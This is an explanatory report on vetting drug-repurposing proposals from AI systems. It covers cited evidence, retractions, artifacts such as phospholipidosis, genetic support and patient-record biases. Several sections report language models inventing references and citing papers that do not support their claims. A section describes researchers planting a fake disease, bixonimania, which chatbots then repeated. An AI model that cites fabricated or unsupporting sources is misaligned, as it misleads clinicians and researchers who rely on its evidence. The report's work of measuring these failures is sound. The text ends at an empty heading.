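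Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) published the best-known count of trial results for drugs that AI helped to discover, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They found that 21 of 24 drugs had succeeded in phase 1, which mainly tests safety in a small number of people, and 4 of 10 in phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works. The phase 1 success rate is well above the industry average, while the phase 2 rate is about average. Because the phase 2 figure is based on only ten drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The count also mixes newly designed molecules with repurposed drugs, and a molecule designed by a program to be well tolerated may pass phase 1 without being any more likely to treat the disease.

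Results had changed little by mid-2026. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) writes that few AI drugs have reached clinical trials and that their advantage in phase 1 might not last into later testing. One prominent candidate, Verge Genomics' VRG50635 for the nerve disease ALS, did not get beyond an early trial. Repurposing has had even less success. Technology Networks notes that many computer methods for finding new uses for existing drugs have yet to produce a drug that the FDA has approved for the use they predicted.

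## Checking the papers behind a proposal

An AI system's proposal is only as good as the papers it draws on and the system's reading of them. Checking those papers is the cheapest part of vetting because it requires no patients or laboratory. It can also be quick, since a reviewer can reject a proposal within minutes if a paper behind it cannot be found or was misread. The steps below run roughly from quickest to slowest.

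| Step | Who or what can do it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that each cited paper exists | A program that looks up titles and identifiers | No match, or an identifier that leads to a different paper |
| 2. Confirm that the paper supports the claim, in the same direction | A person who reads the passage, perhaps after a language model has picked out the obvious mismatches | A reversed effect, a lost "not", or a paper on another subject |
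| 3. Note whether the study was in people, animals or cells | Anyone who reads the methods section | A claim about patients with only mice or cells behind it |
| 4. Look for retractions and published doubts | A program for retractions, a person for doubts | A retraction notice, an editor's expression of concern, or unanswered criticism from readers |
| 5. Find out whether several papers share one dataset | A person who compares cohort names, trial numbers and dates | The same patients under several titles |
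| 6. Search for contrary studies | A researcher or medical librarian | A failed trial that the proposal leaves out |

The vetter has to apply all six steps to each link in a chain like Swanson's, because the evidence that fish oil thins blood and the evidence that Raynaud's patients have thick blood come from different papers. If a system returns only a score, the vetter first has to find the papers behind it.

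### Asking a language model to do the check

A reviewer could skip the procedure, give the claim to a language model and ask for the evidence. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with eight models and 17 causal claims, such as that poor circulation in the leg veins causes chronic foot ulcers. The claims came from an earlier computer analysis of repeat emergency visits by people with diabetes, and four clinicians had judged 11 of them true and 6 false. Each model had to answer yes or no to each claim and, if yes, supply the three strongest papers, each with a link, title, abstract and supporting quotation. Two annotators then checked the answers by hand.

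Most of the models accepted all 11 true claims, but they rejected only one to three of the six false ones, a specificity of 17 to 50 percent. A program that answered yes every time would have judged 11 of the 17 claims correctly, and most of the models did only slightly better.

| Model | Correct verdicts, of 17 | Papers supplied | Papers that exist | Papers that exist and support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
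| Mistral | 12 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen | 12 | 46 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 14 | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini Flash | 12 | 48 | 7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 45 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 46 | 17 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 48 | 26 | 18 |
| Gemini Pro | 12 | 48 | 28 | 21 |

The eight models cited 369 papers, of which 103 existed and 67 supported the claim. The share of real papers ranged from none to 58 percent, depending on the model. Llama-4-Maverick had the best verdicts but almost the worst references, so a correct answer doesn't indicate that the citations behind it are sound.

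The study is small, and its specificity figures are very rough. With only six false claims, one verdict changes a model's specificity by 17 percentage points, and a model that rejected one of the six could have a true specificity anywhere from under 1 percent to 64 percent. The prompt also told each model that it was trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis, which encourages the model to accept it. GPT-4o's results are hard to reconcile. Its score implies that it missed five of the true claims, but it supplied 46 papers. At three papers per accepted claim, that means it accepted nearly all 17 claims.

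At least one of the false claims seems to have been odd, linking high blood fats to a routine medical examination. A plausible but false proposal might be harder to reject. *Accelerating Drug Repurposing with AI* gives some support to this concern. It tested four models of similar age on drug repurposing hypotheses and found them significantly more accurate on 10 benchmark cases than on 30 cases derived from biological pathways.

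The models Ahmed and colleagues tested are all older than today's. Nobody seems to have repeated the test of false claims on current models, but several groups have measured how accurately newer systems cite sources.

### Whether each cited paper exists

Language models have invented references since they came into wide use. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test by Walters and Wilder in which 55 percent of GPT-3.5's citations and 18 percent of GPT-4's were to papers that didn't exist.

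Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. The models invented a paper in 55 percent of their responses. The five models released in 2026 did so in 35 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10 percent, but it declined to answer about half the time and invented 21 percent of the references it did give.

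References to real papers often get details wrong. Topaz and colleagues found that the list of authors was wrong in about half of the references that led to a real paper, usually because the model gave the right first author and made up the rest. Some responses joined a real title to another paper's identifier, so that a title on immunotherapy led to an article on economics. A vetter should therefore look up the title and the identifier separately and check that they lead to the same paper. PubMed, the free search service for Medline, is enough for most medical articles. Crossref, a registry of the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles, covers most of the others.

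Searching removes most invented references. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three models access to ten biomedical databases and set them unsolved research questions. Of the 4,863 identifiers they cited, only about 35 (0.7 percent) led to nothing. Links to web pages are less reliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses that ten systems cited had probably never existed. In a second set of questions, health was among the worst of 32 fields for broken links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links, broken links fell to under 1 percent of citations.

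Developers can also build the check into the system. *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology* (Park, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that gave a model a fixed set of labeled evidence on irradiated cells. If the model cited a label outside the set, the program made it try again, up to three times. The final hypotheses contained no invalid references, as expected from a system that rejects them. But a valid label shows only that the cited item was in the set given to the model.

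Invented references have also entered the published papers that these systems read. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that an audit of 2.5 million biomedical articles, led by Topaz, found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 articles. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of those articles. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) puts the rate at one article in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The true rates are probably higher because, according to Practical Neurology, the audit left out references without PubMed identifiers and did not measure how many fakes it missed. If a cited paper takes its key fact from another paper, the vetter has to look up that paper too.

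### Whether the paper supports the claim

A working link can lead to the wrong paper. One model that Jeong tested reported that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91 percent effective, which was roughly right, but the identifier it gave belonged to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine. A second language model compared 4,649 real citations with the claims attached to them. It rated 15.9 percent of the papers as not supporting the claim, 46.7 percent as partly supporting it and 37.4 percent as fully supporting it.

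These figures depend on who or what judges the citations. Another company's model put the unsupported share at 10.6 percent, and a few people without medical expertise who checked a sample flagged an even smaller share. Jeong has not yet compared these verdicts with those of medical experts. Unsupported citations, which no link checker will catch, were still at least ten times as common as invented ones by either model's count.

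Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a larger gap on general topics. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked, but the linked page supported only 39 to 77 percent of the facts attached to it. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The test may be somewhat harsh, because it counted a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it. Even so, a long reference list does not make this step unnecessary.

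Knowledge graphs have a similar problem, but it is harder to see. Programs extract many of the graphs' edges from text, and the user sees the relation without the sentence it came from. SemRep, a program from the US National Library of Medicine, supplies relations to many discovery systems. In *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*, Kilicoglu and colleagues (2020) compared its output with relations that people had marked by hand, and found that 55 percent of its relations were correct by a strict standard and 69 percent by a looser one. Even at the looser rate, both edges of a two-edge path would be correct only about 48 percent of the time (0.69 × 0.69), if the errors are independent.

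Some invented sentences show how such errors arise:

- "Drug X did not reduce seizures" becomes "X treats seizures" if the program misses the negation.
- "Seizures in patients taking drug X" may describe a side effect, but a program could record it as a treatment.
- "We examined whether drug X reduces seizures" states a question, and the answer may be no.
- "Loss of protein Y worsened seizures" suggests that Y protects against them, so a drug that blocks Y could do harm even though the graph correctly links Y to seizures.

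The vetter should compare each claim with the original sentence in the paper and check four things: what acted on what, whether the effect went up or down, whether the investigators observed the effect or only proposed it, and what they compared it with. A language model can do the first pass, but someone who knows the subject should read the passages that the hypothesis depends on. Abstracts are often not enough, because a side effect or a failed secondary measure may appear only in the full text.

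### People, animals or cells

Titles are a poor guide to what the investigators studied. In *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?*, Triunfol and Gouveia (2021) looked at 623 papers on Alzheimer's research in mice and found that about a third did not mention mice in the title. A system that reads mainly titles and abstracts can easily turn such a paper into a claim about patients. PubMed labels most articles as being about humans or animals, which helps with sorting, but a reviewer can confirm which were studied by reading the methods section.

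The vetter should record the answer for each link separately. If one paper shows that a drug lowers a protein in mice and another shows that the same protein is high in patients, nobody has yet shown that the drug lowers it in patients. For cell studies, the vetter should also note the cell type, which misled people about chloroquine, and the drug concentration, which misled them about ivermectin. The vetter can find both in the methods section and then ask how they compare with those in a patient.

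### Retracted and doubtful papers

A journal retracts a paper when it no longer considers the findings reliable, but the paper's influence can continue through systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, a study in *The BMJ*, found 1,330 retracted randomized trials and 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of them in their calculations. They then recalculated 3,902 of the pooled results without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect reversed in 8.4 percent, statistical significance changed in 16.0 percent, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7 percent. (These are percentages of results that contained a retracted trial, not of all pooled results.)

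One review compared droperidol with granisetron, two drugs for nausea after surgery. Across all 19 trials, nausea was 36 percent more common with droperidol. Sixteen of the trials had since been retracted, and the other three showed no clear difference. Another review looked at a possible new use for ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs. Its four pooled trials suggested, with much uncertainty, that the drugs helped patients walk farther. After Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials, the remaining two showed that patients walked less far. Results that pooled few trials were the most fragile, and most repurposing proposals don't have many trials behind them.

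Software can find retractions easily. Retraction Watch keeps a free database of them, PubMed marks retracted articles, and reference managers such as Zotero warn users automatically. Routine checks would have helped a good deal, because 38 percent of the reviews were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted. A vetter should check both a cited review and the trials it includes for retractions.

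The other 62 percent came out before any retraction, so their authors had no retraction to find. CRESS, a French research institute, reports a similar pattern in leading medical journals, where 74 percent of 50 affected reviews appeared before the retraction. In the data of Xu and colleagues, half of the retractions took more than 21 months and a quarter took more than seven years. Many unreliable papers are never retracted, and BMJ Group's *Beyond retractions* calls retractions the tip of a much larger iceberg. The Egyptian ivermectin preprint, for example, was still online when a student noticed its duplicated patients. Journals do sometimes retract trials that matter for repurposing, such as a trial of leucovorin, a form of folate, for autism.

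Paper mills make the delay more serious. These businesses produce fake or very poor manuscripts and sell authorship to people who need publications. Xu and colleagues counted 172 retracted trials from paper mills, 13 percent of the total, all from 2011 or later. If a paper hasn't been retracted, a vetter can look for criticism on PubPeer, where readers comment on published articles, and for the trial's entry in a public registry. Only 19 percent of the retracted trials were registered. Many legitimate older trials weren't registered either, so a missing entry is a reason to look harder but doesn't prove fraud.

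### A disease that researchers invented

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team began testing whether false medical information would get into language models. They invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly caused sore eyes and pink eyelids in people who looked at screens too much. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the two blog posts and two preprints they wrote about it. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one preprint stated that the entire paper was made up.

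In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Osmanovic Thunström said in an interview with Scientific American, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that when she described only symptoms, the models first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

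Three researchers in India also mistook the preprints for real sources and cited them in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their paper, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the models treat the disease as more credible. One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), stayed online from May 6, 2024 until the server withdrew it on April 10, 2026. During those 23 months, an automatic retraction check would not have flagged it, but anyone who read the methods would have known not to rely on it.

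The bixonimania test used a new word that appeared nowhere else, so the models had no genuine papers to compare with the fakes. A false claim about a well-studied disease would appear alongside many genuine papers. Rare diseases are closer to the bixonimania case because fewer papers cover them, and they are also where developers hope repurposing systems will be most useful.

### Several papers from one dataset

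Five papers that agree are much less persuasive if they all analyzed the same people. This overlap is common among papers that use the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a public dataset of thousands of measurements of Americans' health, diet and blood chemistry. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Spick and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that each used NHANES to link a single factor to a single disease. About four such papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 by early October. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills account for much of the increase.

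A paper of this type takes little work, since researchers can reuse the template and change the factor or the disease. If they test 100 factors that have nothing to do with a disease, about five will pass the usual test of significance by chance, and those five are the most likely to be published. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons in 28 of the papers, all on depression, only about half of the associations remained significant. A discovery program that reads the literature would record all the associations as separate findings.

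Sometimes the shared source is harder to spot because the papers are of different kinds. A proposal might cite a trial, a systematic review that relies mainly on that trial, and a clinical guideline that relies on the review. Xu and colleagues traced 68 reviews whose conclusions had been distorted by retracted trials and found 157 guideline documents that used those reviews. To count independent sources, a vetter can list each paper's cohort name, registration number, hospitals, recruitment dates and number of patients, and treat papers with matching details as one study.

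### Contrary studies that the system left out

The first five steps examine only what the system cited, so a proposal can pass all of them and still omit the trial that refutes it. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested how fully AI systems report the evidence. They gave the systems questions already answered by Cochrane, an international network known for careful systematic reviews. They blocked access to those reviews so the systems had to use other sources, then compared the answers with Cochrane's conclusions fact by fact.

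The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high only if the review supports most of the system's facts and the system gives most of the review's facts. The best of eight systems scored 0.337. Among systems built for long research reports, 55 to 75 percent of the conclusions contained at least one fact that the review contradicted. Google's AI Overview, OpenEvidence (a service for clinicians) and other consumer tools scored between 0.361 and 0.522, even though they could read the reviews.

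The scores make the systems look somewhat worse than they are, because a true statement counts against them if the review doesn't mention it. Two medical experts who judged the same statements agreed only 69 percent of the time on whether the review supported them. But Jung and colleagues found omissions and contradictions often enough that a vetter should never rely on the system that made a proposal to report the case against that proposal.

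If a Cochrane review covers the drug and the disease, the vetter should read it first. Most new proposals have no such review, so the vetter has to search PubMed for the two names together, without words like "benefit" or "improves" that would filter out studies in which the drug failed. If the proposal rests on a chain of links, each link needs its own search. Public registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov are also worth searching, since they list trials that journals never published. If a trial of the drug for that disease ended years ago and no results have appeared, the vetter should ask its investigators what happened.

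## Testing whether the proposed link is causal

A proposal can rest on real papers, correctly read, and still be wrong about patients. In the 1980s, for example, many doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to prevent sudden death after a heart attack, because patients with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly and the drugs suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned patients whose extra beats had responded to one of the drugs to receive either that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

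Both links were true. But extra beats may mainly be a sign of a damaged heart, and if so, suppressing them doesn't repair the damage. The drugs also slow the heart's electrical signals, which can set off a more dangerous rhythm. A chain of links describes only one of the pathways through which a drug affects a patient. If a drug cuts deaths by 20 percent through one pathway and raises them by 40 percent through another, deaths rise by 12 percent overall (0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12), even if every paper on the helpful pathway is correct.

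Chains also break when the papers describe different conditions:

- **Dose.** A drug may have an effect only at concentrations that no patient could tolerate.
- **Tissue.** Tamoxifen blocks the action of estrogen in the breast but imitates it in the lining of the uterus, so "tamoxifen blocks estrogen" is a good guide to one cancer and a bad guide to another.
- **Disease stage.** A drug that interrupts the process that starts a disease may do nothing for people who already have it.

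An edge in a knowledge graph usually omits all three. The tests below, listed roughly in order of cost, check for these failures before anyone pays for a trial.

### Whether a safe dose reaches the working concentration

The easiest test compares the concentration that a safe dose produces in patients with the concentration that produced half of the drug's maximum effect in cells. Both figures are usually published. The vetter divides the patient figure by the cell figure to get a ratio, r. For a simple drug effect, the expected share of the maximum effect is r / (1 + r), which is 91 percent when r is 10, 50 percent when r is 1 and 9 percent when r is 0.1.

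For example, an invented drug might have half its maximum effect in cells at 2 micromolar. Its label gives a peak blood level of 400 nanograms per milliliter, which is 1 micromolar because a mole of the drug weighs 400 grams. That makes r a promising 0.5 before protein binding is taken into account. According to the label, 95 percent of the drug binds to proteins in the blood, and in general only the unbound part can enter cells. The free concentration is therefore 0.05 micromolar, r falls to 0.025, and the expected effect is about 2 percent of the maximum. The dose would have to rise 40-fold to reach the level that worked in the dish. Ivermectin for COVID-19 failed a simpler version of this calculation.

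A drug's level in blood can differ from its level in the diseased tissue. Some drugs build up in the lungs or liver to many times their level in blood, and many barely enter the brain. A low ratio should therefore rule out a proposal only if the drug doesn't accumulate where it has to act and nobody can deliver it there directly, for instance by inhaler. A high ratio shows only that the drug could reach its target, and the cell result may still be misleading.

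### Whether the laboratory effect is an artifact

By 2021, researchers had reported 1,974 drugs and experimental compounds with activity against the COVID-19 virus in laboratory tests. Almost all of them act on human proteins, many of which have no obvious connection to one another or to the virus, so a shared side effect seemed a more likely explanation than hundreds of separate discoveries. In *Drug-induced phospholipidosis confounds drug repurposing for SARS-CoV-2* (*Science*, 2021), Tummino, Rezelj and colleagues identified phospholipidosis as a candidate.

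The researchers had started with drugs that bind sigma receptors, human proteins that seemed to matter for infection. Some drugs that bound the receptors tightly had no effect on the virus. Chemists then altered one strong compound, PB28, so that it no longer bound the receptors, and it still blocked the virus. Nearly all the active drugs had a greasy part and a positively charged part. Such drugs, called cationic amphiphilic, collect in the cell's digestive compartments and disturb its handling of fats until fatty membranes pile up, a known side effect called phospholipidosis. The virus copies itself inside membranes that it takes from the cell, so the disturbance may well interfere with that copying.

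Tummino and colleagues measured phospholipidosis and the amount of virus for 16 drugs, each at several concentrations. The more phospholipidosis a drug caused, the less virus they found, and this relationship accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in the amount of virus. They then looked at 310 hits from 12 published screens. Sixty percent had the chemical features of these drugs, and 34 percent also closely resembled a compound already known to cause phospholipidosis.

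Tummino and colleagues then gave infected mice four of the most potent drugs: amiodarone, sertraline, tamoxifen and PB28. Drug levels in the lungs were often 10 to 1,000 times the concentration that had halved the virus in cells, so the drugs would have passed the concentration check easily. Yet they had little effect on the virus, while remdesivir, which acts on the virus itself, cut viral levels by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Each group had only four or five mice, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

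By then, drugs of this type had entered 316 clinical trials for COVID-19. Of these, 57 percent tested hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine, and the other 136 tested 33 other drugs. Tummino and colleagues roughly estimate the cost at more than $6 billion.

Diesendorf, Roll and colleagues (2023) dispute this explanation in *Drug-induced phospholipidosis is not correlated with the inhibition of SARS-CoV-2*. They note that chloroquine causes phospholipidosis but does not stop the virus in a human lung cell line, while the antidepressant fluoxetine stops it in both those cells and slices of human lung. They conclude that the effect depends on the cells. If so, phospholipidosis is not a general antiviral mechanism, and some drugs that cause it may block the virus in another way. A vetter would be equally suspicious of a hit from a screen in monkey kidney cells under either explanation, but the disagreement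 matters more for a drug like fluoxetine, which a strict filter for phospholipidosis would discard.

A first check takes minutes because it relies on two properties listed in chemical databases. Tummino and colleagues flagged a drug if it dissolves at least 1,000 times more readily in an oily solvent than in water and at least half of its molecules carry a positive charge at the acidity of blood. The filter caught 16 of 18 such drugs they had already tested, though it misses unusual ones such as the antibiotic azithromycin. *Experimental and machine learning-based exploration of repurposed drugs* describes a newer resource, with laboratory results for more than 5,000 drugs and a program that predicts the effect from a drug's structure. A laboratory can settle most remaining cases by adding a fluorescent fat to the cells and looking for clumps.

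Phospholipidosis is irrelevant to drugs that work on the patient's immune system, as baricitinib does. Other fields have their own artifacts. For example, a compound that poisons cells will also reduce the virus growing in them, and may shrink a tumor sample without acting specifically on cancer. The comparison used in the PB28 experiment is useful in all of these fields. If a close chemical relative lacks the proposed action but works just as well, the proposed action does not explain the drug's effect.

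### Genetic support for the target

Inherited differences between people can sometimes show whether a protein matters in human disease, which cells and mice can't. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, compared drug programs whose target had a genetic link to the disease with programs whose target had none. They estimated that programs with the genetic link were 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval. The advantage differed between fields of medicine and grew with confidence that researchers had identified the right gene. It hardly depended on how strongly the gene variant affected the disease, which makes sense because a drug can change a protein far more than a common variant does.

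The figure is easy to overinterpret because only about 10 percent of clinical programs end in approval. If 8 percent of unsupported programs succeeded, about 21 percent of supported ones would, and nearly four in five supported programs would still fail. The comparison also covers drugs that companies had already judged good enough to test in people, and an untested proposal has not passed that filter.

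*Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* raises a second problem with earlier estimates of the same kind. Those estimates were based on finished programs and didn't account for whether the genetic evidence came before the drug, so they may not predict how well newly chosen targets will do. King, Davis and Degner (2019) partly addressed this in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* They found that genetically supported targets had a more than twofold advantage where the causal gene was clear. For diseases caused by a single gene, the genetic evidence also predicted later approvals.

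Mendelian randomization also estimates the size of a causal effect. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. Some copies make slightly more or less of a protein, so inheritance in effect randomly assigns people to different levels of it from conception. Later illness and habits can't change that assignment. The best-known success is PCSK9, a protein that keeps cholesterol in the blood. People who inherit a weak copy of its gene have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, and drugs that block the protein now lower patients' cholesterol and prevent heart attacks.

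The basic calculation divides the variant's effect on the disease by its effect on the suspected cause. In an invented example, a variant lowers cholesterol by 0.4 units and the log odds of heart disease by 0.2. The effect per unit of cholesterol is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so lowering cholesterol by one unit would multiply the odds by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

The division gives the right answer only if the variant affects the disease solely through cholesterol. Many genes have several functions, so this condition often fails. The variant must also not be more common in a group, such as people of one ancestry, that has more heart disease for unrelated reasons. Even a sound result describes the effect of a small difference in cholesterol over a lifetime, whereas a patient may start a drug at 70 and take it for two years. Most of these studies also measure what affects the risk of getting a disease,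 which may differ from what slows the disease down. Many targets have no suitable variant, so a lack of genetic support is only weak evidence against a proposal.

### How comparisons in patient records go wrong

If the drug is already in use, hospital and insurance records may show whether people who took it did better. The most common problem with this comparison is confounding by indication, which occurs when the reason a drug was prescribed also affects the outcome. For example, people on metformin usually have diabetes, which raises the risk of dementia, so comparing them with everyone else could make metformin look harmful even if it protected the brain. The usual remedy is to compare the drug with another one prescribed for the same condition.

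Immortal time bias occurs when patients are counted as drug users during the time before they started the drug. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease that kills 20 percent of patients a year, and a drug for it has no effect. In the first year, 200 die. Half of the 800 survivors then start the drug, and 80 people in each half die in the second year. An analyst who sorts patients by whether they ever took the drug finds 80 deaths among 400 users (20 percent) and 280 among 600 non-users (47 percent). The drug seems to have cut deaths by more than half because patients had to survive the first year to become users. Counting deaths in both groups only from the time the users start treatment removes the error.

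Researchers can look for leftover bias with a negative control, a comparison in which the treatment cannot have had any effect. If flu vaccine seems to prevent deaths in July, when there is hardly any flu, the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

Target trial emulation combines these precautions. Researchers first write out the randomized trial they would run if they could: who may enter, which treatments they would compare, when follow-up starts, and what counts as an outcome. They then pick patients from the records to match each part. *High-throughput target trial emulation for Alzheimer’s disease drug repurposing with real-world data* (Zang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to many Alzheimer's drug candidates at once. The method prevents design mistakes such as immortal time, but it cannot adjust for things that the records leave out, such as education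 or frailty.

### ChatGPT's candidates for Alzheimer's disease

Yan, Grabowska and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging generative AI to prioritize drug repurposing candidates for Alzheimer's disease*, checked a language model's proposals directly against patient records. In May 2023 the researchers, most of them at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, asked ChatGPT to list the 20 most promising existing drugs for the disease and then to check its list. Ten repetitions gave 59 different drugs. The researchers looked for the ten most frequently proposed drugs in the records of Vanderbilt patients and of All of Us, a national research program.

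For each drug, the researchers compared people who had taken it by the age of 65 with similar people who never had, and counted new diagnoses of Alzheimer's over the next ten years. When they pooled the two sets of records, three drugs had a statistically significant hazard ratio below 1: metformin at 0.67 (confidence interval 0.55 to 0.81), the blood pressure drug losartan at 0.76 (0.60 to 0.95), and the cholesterol drug simvastatin at 0.84 (0.73 to 0.98). Two of the ten drugs had too few cases to test.

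Setting the metformin comparison beside the trial it stands in for shows where it is weak:

| Part of the design | Randomized prevention trial | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Start metformin at a set dose | Any recorded use by 65, at any dose and for any length of time |
| Comparison group | Placebo or another diabetes drug | People whose records never show metformin |
| Start of the clock | Day of assignment | Age 65, possibly years after the first dose |
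| What makes the groups alike | Chance | Matching on sex, race, length of record after 65 and the drug's main use |
| Outcome | The same memory tests for everyone | A diagnosis code in the record |

Starting both groups at 65 avoids the crude form of immortal time bias. But the researchers excluded anyone who first took the drug after 65, which makes the comparison group look a little sicker than it should. For example, that group loses the seven healthy years of someone who stayed well until 72 and then started metformin. Diabetics who never take metformin may also differ from those who do, since doctors avoid the drug in patients with badly damaged kidneys. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that matching left the metformin and simvastatin groups somewhat unequal, but they expect this to have hidden a benefit rather than created a false one.

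Testing eight drugs at the usual threshold of 0.05 gives about a one in three chance of at least one false positive if none of them works. Correcting for eight tests lowers the threshold to about 0.006, which metformin easily meets but losartan (p = 0.017) and simvastatin (p = 0.024) do not. Losartan's results also conflicted, with a ratio below 1 at Vanderbilt and above 1 in All of Us. In RADAR, a randomized trial reported in 2021, a year of losartan did not slow brain shrinkage in people who already had Alzheimer's.

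The study is even weaker evidence about ChatGPT than about the drugs. All 59 candidates already had at least one publication on their use in Alzheimer's, and the study had no comparison list, such as ten drugs named by a specialist or ten common drugs picked at random. Wei-Qi Wei, who led the work, told Vanderbilt Health that the list was "surprisingly rational" and that some of the drugs were already under study. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* objects that how often a model names a drug is not the probability that the drug works, a limit that Yan and colleagues also acknowledge. The evidence justifies more study of metformin, but that was already justified before anyone asked ChatGPT. The group has since combined genetics with patient records to search for Alzheimer's drugs, in *Integrating genetically predicted transcriptomic signatures with longitudinal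 real-world data* (Grabowska, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

### Semaglutide and the EVOKE trials

Semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, had much better support than anything on ChatGPT's list. Mecca (2026), in *Considering evoke and evoke+ outcomes for future Alzheimer’s disease drug development*, reports that clinical data had shown fewer new cases of dementia with drugs of its class, the GLP-1 receptor agonists, and that preclinical work was promising. The mechanism was plausible, since these drugs reduce inflammation and improve the body's response to insulin. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer’s disease* notes that no AI system proposed using semaglutide for Alzheimer's, but the case for it had the same kinds of support as a good AI proposal.

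Earlier trials in patients were less encouraging. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists, metabolic syndrome, and Alzheimer's disease* reports that a year of the related drug liraglutide did not improve the brain's use of glucose, the main measure in the ELAD trial, although patients taking the drug did better on one secondary measure of thinking. A small pilot trial of exenatide, another related drug, found no clear benefit.

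The EVOKE and EVOKE+ trials enrolled 3,808 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia and confirmed amyloid, the protein that builds up in Alzheimer's. Half took a daily semaglutide pill and half a placebo for two years. The main measure was an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning on which higher scores are worse. *GLP-1 receptor agonists as potential disease-modifying agents in Parkinson’s and Alzheimer’s disease* gives the results. In EVOKE, both groups worsened by 2.3 points, with a difference of −0.08 (confidence interval −0.35 to 0.20). In EVOKE+, scores worsened by 2.2 points on semaglutide and 2.1 on placebo, a difference of 0.10 (−0.17 to 0.38). These intervals are narrow enough to be informative, since even their most favorable values would mean that semaglutide slowed the decline by only about 15 percent in EVOKE and 8 percent in EVOKE+.

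Researchers have offered several explanations for the gap between the records and the trials. The simplest is that the records showed who developed dementia, often over years of treatment for diabetes, while the trials tested whether the drug slowed a disease that had already begun. If that explains the gap, semaglutide might still prevent dementia, and *Semaglutide in cognitive dysfunction* argues for research on prevention. Confounding could also have produced the association in the records, because patients who get a newer and more expensive drug may be wealthier and healthier.

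A third explanation, which relates to the concentration check, is that too little semaglutide reached the brain. *GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties* cites measurements in patients that put the drug's level in spinal fluid at less than 0.1 percent of its level in blood. That would rule out a drug that has to act inside the brain, but semaglutide might have helped from outside it by calming inflammation in the rest of the body. The low level was therefore a reason for doubt but didn't disprove the proposal. The drug did shift several markers in spinal fluid in the hoped-for direction, including forms of tau, a protein that tangles inside dying nerve cells. But patients who took it declined just as fast as those who didn't, so a proposal that rests on a change in such markers still needs a trial that measures how patients function.

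### Acetaminophen in pregnancy and autism

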